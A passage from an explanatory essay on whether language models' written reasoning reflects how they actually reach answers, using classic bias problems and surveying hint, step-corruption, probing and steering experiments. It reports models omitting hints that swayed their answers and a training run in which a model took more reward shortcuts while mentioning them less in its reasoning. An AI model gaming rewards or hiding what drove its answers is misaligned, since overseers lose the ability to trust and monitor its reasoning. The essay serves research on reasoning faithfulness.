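A checker also accepts the stated assumptions without testing them. If someone assumes that no feminist is a bank teller, so P(A and B) = 0, and that P(A) is greater than 0, the checker will correctly confirm that P(A and B) is less than P(A). This is the "feminists do not work in banks" argument in formal notation, and it is still valid but unsound.

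Translation into a formal statement was less of a problem for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis already had a precise mathematical statement. The Linda problem is in everyday English, and people disagree about whether "probable" in the question means mathematical probability. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the question.

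## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem by writing 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, then 2x = 0.10, then "5 cents". A step grader would find nothing wrong. But the model may have reproduced "5 cents" from its training text, in which case the algebra made no difference to the answer. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Neither soundness nor faithfulness guarantees the other.

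| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model gets 5 cents from the equation | The model recalls 5 cents and writes the equation anyway |
| Unsound | The model gets 5 cents by making two errors that cancel out | The model recalls 5 cents and writes the two errors as its explanation |

Step grading separates the rows of this table but not the columns, because the text in both columns can be identical.

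The order of the text partly settles whether the reasoning produced the answer. If a reply gives the answer first, the explanation after it can't have produced the answer, because a model writes from beginning to end. Reasoning that comes before the answer could have affected it, but didn't necessarily. A model might also recall the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents, and use the algebra to check it. The algebra then matters if a different result would have changed the answer.

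### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers test faithfulness by changing what the model reads, what it writes or what happens inside it.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint, such as "a professor thinks it's 10 cents" | If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits a cause | Whether the rest of the reasoning is faithful |
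| Cut the reasoning short and make the model answer | If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing steps | Whether it uses those steps when it writes them |
| Corrupt a step, for example to 2x = 0.14 | If the answer becomes 7 cents, the model used the step | Whether a model that still answers 5 cents ignored the error or corrected it |
| Paraphrase the steps | If the answer changes, it depended on the exact wording | Whether the model used the meaning |
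| Forbid written reasoning | Whether the model can answer without it | Whether it uses the reasoning when it writes some |
| Read the internal activity with a probe | Whether the answer is predictable before the reasoning starts | Whether that early information determines the answer |
| Change the internal activity | Whether the change affects the answer | Whether the model normally relies on the pattern that was changed |

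### The effect of a step

Corrupting a step also gives a way to measure how much it matters. The *effect of a step* is the change in the probability of the answer when someone alters that step:

effect = P(answer with the original step) − P(answer with the altered step)

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure how much a reasoning step affects the model's answer. They add small random amounts to the numbers in the step, stop the reasoning there and prompt the model for its final answer. They run this test with the earlier steps intact, then with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects, regardless of whether the step made the answer more or less likely.

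For example, the step 2x = 0.10 can be changed to 2x = 0.14. The step before it, x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, becomes x + (x + 1.00) = 1.14 when altered. The table gives invented probabilities that each of two models answers "5 cents".

| Model | Earlier step | With 2x = 0.10 | With 2x = 0.14 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Intact | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| C | Altered | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| D | Intact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
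| D | Altered | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Model C's score is (0.08 + 0.70)/2 = 0.39. When the first equation is intact, the model can still get 5 cents from it, so altering the second has little effect on the answer. When the first equation is wrong, the answer depends largely on the second.

Model D's score is 0 because it answers 5 cents whatever the steps contain. It may have recalled the answer or calculated it from the question without writing the calculation down. The score would be 0 in both cases, so unfaithful reasoning doesn't prove recall.

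### Bias problems with and without written steps

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to bias problems with and without written reasoning. They used 150 new problems modelled on Frederick's three-item test. A third of these were like the bat-and-ball problem, but with new objects and prices. Another problem was to work out how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours.

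A 2022 version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. When the prompt added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", the model wrote out steps every time. Correct answers rose to 28% and tempting ones fell to 29%, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. The written steps clearly affected the answers, but the model often made a different error in place of the tempting one.

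Hagendorff and colleagues later did the reverse with the ChatGPT models, telling them to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. GPT-4's correct answers fell only from 95% to 88%, while its tempting answers rose from 0% to 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by about four points, which could be chance. GPT-4 evidently didn't need written steps for most of these problems. It may still have used them when it wrote them, as someone who can do a sum in their head may still follow the steps they write down.

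They also showed that a model can learn to answer such problems without writing any steps. With 30 solved examples placed before each problem, GPT-3's accuracy on the bat-and-ball type rose from 0% to about 78%. On the tailoring type, where the answer is the duration given in the question, two examples raised it from 2% to 92%. The model could have picked up shortcuts such as halving the tempting answer. If it used one and then wrote out sound algebra, the algebra wouldn't describe how it got the answer.

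These models are old, and the written reasoning of newer ones can strongly affect their answers. On the simplified puzzles that Jang and colleagues used, turning on extended reasoning made three of four models perform much worse.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, studied the internal activity of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on problems about several kinds of bias, including neglect of base rates. They trained probes to tell prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that didn't. The first probes were over 99% accurate, but they had only learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared in just one set of prompts. The researchers then gave both sets similar instructions, one recommending the mental shortcut and the other warning against it. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average.

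This design is better, but the two sets of prompts still contain different advice. A probe could succeed by detecting which advice the prompt contained, whether or not the model used the shortcut.

Huang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity by subtracting the pattern they associated with a bias, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, random patterns reduced them too, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better, so it isn't clear that they had found the cause of the bias. The setting that worked best for Qwen on the judgment problems also lowered its score on general tests by 19 percentage points. The researchers didn't compare the internal patterns with what the models wrote, so we can't tell from their results whether written reasoning on bias problems is faithful.

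### Hints the reasoning doesn't mention

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. The hint might be an expert's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

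Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their cases. The low rates of 2025 therefore don't apply to every reasoning model.

The rates also depend on the hints and on how researchers score the replies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, well above the 39% that Anthropic reported. The DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so only 7% of the time. Young cites an analysis in which three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

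Readers who see only the final reply will miss many of these admissions. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final replies are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning.

Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave this way, their written reasoning is most likely to omit the influences that help them answer correctly. Remembering the answer to the Linda problem would be one such influence. Hint experiments show that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, but they don't measure how often it omits recall. Researchers can't easily remove a memory from a model and ask again,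 as they can with a hint in a prompt.

### Steps with almost no effect

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps that reasoning models write have minimal effect on their answers. The figures come from a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, who have since added newer models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering the step changed the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super.

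Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some appeared to be checks of the model's own work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct check in place. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

A step with little effect on the answer may be redundant rather than fake. If a student works out a sum in two ways, spoiling one of them won't change the answer. Altering the earlier steps as well, as in the example of Model C, solves part of this problem. But the question stays the same, so a model that can redo the calculation from it may ignore a wrong number in the steps.

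A more serious problem is that Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the altered step. If a solution needs forty steps, a model that has to answer after the third will probably be wrong whether or not that step is altered. The third step will then score close to zero, even if every later step depends on it. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

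Zhao and colleagues found that they could delete the lowest-scoring half of the steps with little loss of accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly did harm. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because once the later steps are on the page, the model may no longer need the earlier ones that led to them. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened solutions, and it still solved 88% of its MATH problems while writing 488 tokens on average instead of 732. It could evidently do without a third of its usual text. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% *of* 732.)

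They also found an internal pattern that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In cases where a Qwen model had ignored an error in a step, they added the pattern to the model's internal activity at that step. On one set of competition problems, this made the model's answer wrong in up to 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random pattern. This is much stronger evidence than the CogBias intervention provided, because random patterns did almost as well as the learned ones there.

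A model may need its written reasoning without using what the words mean. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Extra text of any kind gives a model more computation before it answers. So if cutting the reasoning short lowers accuracy, that doesn't by itself show that the model was using the argument. Corrupting the steps tests this better.

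### Easy problems and hard ones

The written steps seem to matter more on harder problems. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, a forced early answer, and a monitor that reads only the text so far. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor was. On harder questions, the probe improved along with the monitor as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer.

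Jang and colleagues' results on competition problems are consistent with this, since Qwen3-32B solved far fewer of the original problems when they cut its reasoning short.

The familiar human-bias problems are short and widely published, so they are probably closer to the exam questions. None of these experiments used the Linda problem, but a current model would probably choose "bank teller" with or without an explanation. The explanation might matter for an altered version, since the model would have to detect that the familiar answer no longer fits.

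The type of model matters too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict the answers of ordinary chat models before the models wrote any reasoning, and that changing the internal pattern the probes relied on could flip those answers. In the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, the probes did considerably worse on every set of questions except one about anachronisms. They predicted the answers in that set well, but changing the pattern flipped almost none of them. A probe can therefore predict an answer accurately from a pattern that doesn't determine it.

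Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found more evidence of early decisions in reasoning models, in this case about whether to call an outside tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Changing the internal pattern reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. This is good evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the researchers knew what had caused the change and the model wrote a different reason.

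*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a probe applied after the reasoning may only pick up the explanation the model has just written. In an experiment it reports, a probe three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the model's decision no better than a method that used only text. At the end, the probe's score jumped to 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probing only at the end couldn't have shown when the decision formed.

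Future models may also need less written reasoning for hard problems. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". Such techniques repeat some of a model's internal computation before it writes the next piece of text, so more of the work can happen without being written down. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a blog post from around the same time, the technique can make written reasoning less faithful, but the report did not describe this as a problem in practice with Astra.

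### Training that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google found signs of this in a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes earned the reward without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no released model. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

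If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that the pressure reduced them, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

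The result raises a concern about the training methods in the previous section, which reward models for sound written steps. A model could earn that reward by recalling an answer and writing a derivation that the grader rates highly. Tests of those methods measured whether the reasoning was sound, so we don't know whether it also became more or less faithful.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

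People also explain their choices after making them, as participants in Wason's card experiments seem to have done. Hagendorff and colleagues compare GPT-4's ability to answer without written steps to the intuition people develop from seeing similar problems. A maths teacher who knows the bat-and-ball problem well will think of 5 cents immediately and then write the algebra for the class. The teacher didn't use the algebra to get the answer this time, but it is still a good reason to believe the answer.

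For a student who wants to know why the ball costs 5 cents, a sound explanation is enough. Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the explanation to predict how the model will answer other problems. If the model got its answer from the equation, it should also answer correctly when the problem changes and it writes a different equation. If it remembered the answer, the equation doesn't reliably predict how it will answer the changed problem.

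Researchers disagree about how far the written reasoning of the strongest models reflects how they reach their answers. In Quanta Magazine's essay, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a person would, and he attributes some earlier criticism of reasoning models to a quirk in obsolete ones. But that criticism was about whether models could solve certain puzzles, and newer models could solve them all and still write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they did it.

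Outsiders can't easily tell whether the written reasoning produced the answer, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. The chain of thought that OpenAI released for a mathematical proof in 2026 was a rewritten summary. Altering a step in a summary can't show whether the model used the original step.

Outsiders can still look for replies whose steps and answer disagree. In the stamp problem, Bard argued correctly for turning over two letters but then named only one, so its argument can hardly have produced its answer. This check misses unfaithful reasoning when the steps and answer agree. If a model recalls "5 cents" from memory and writes algebra that also gives 5 cents, the reply will look the same as one in which the algebra produced the answer.
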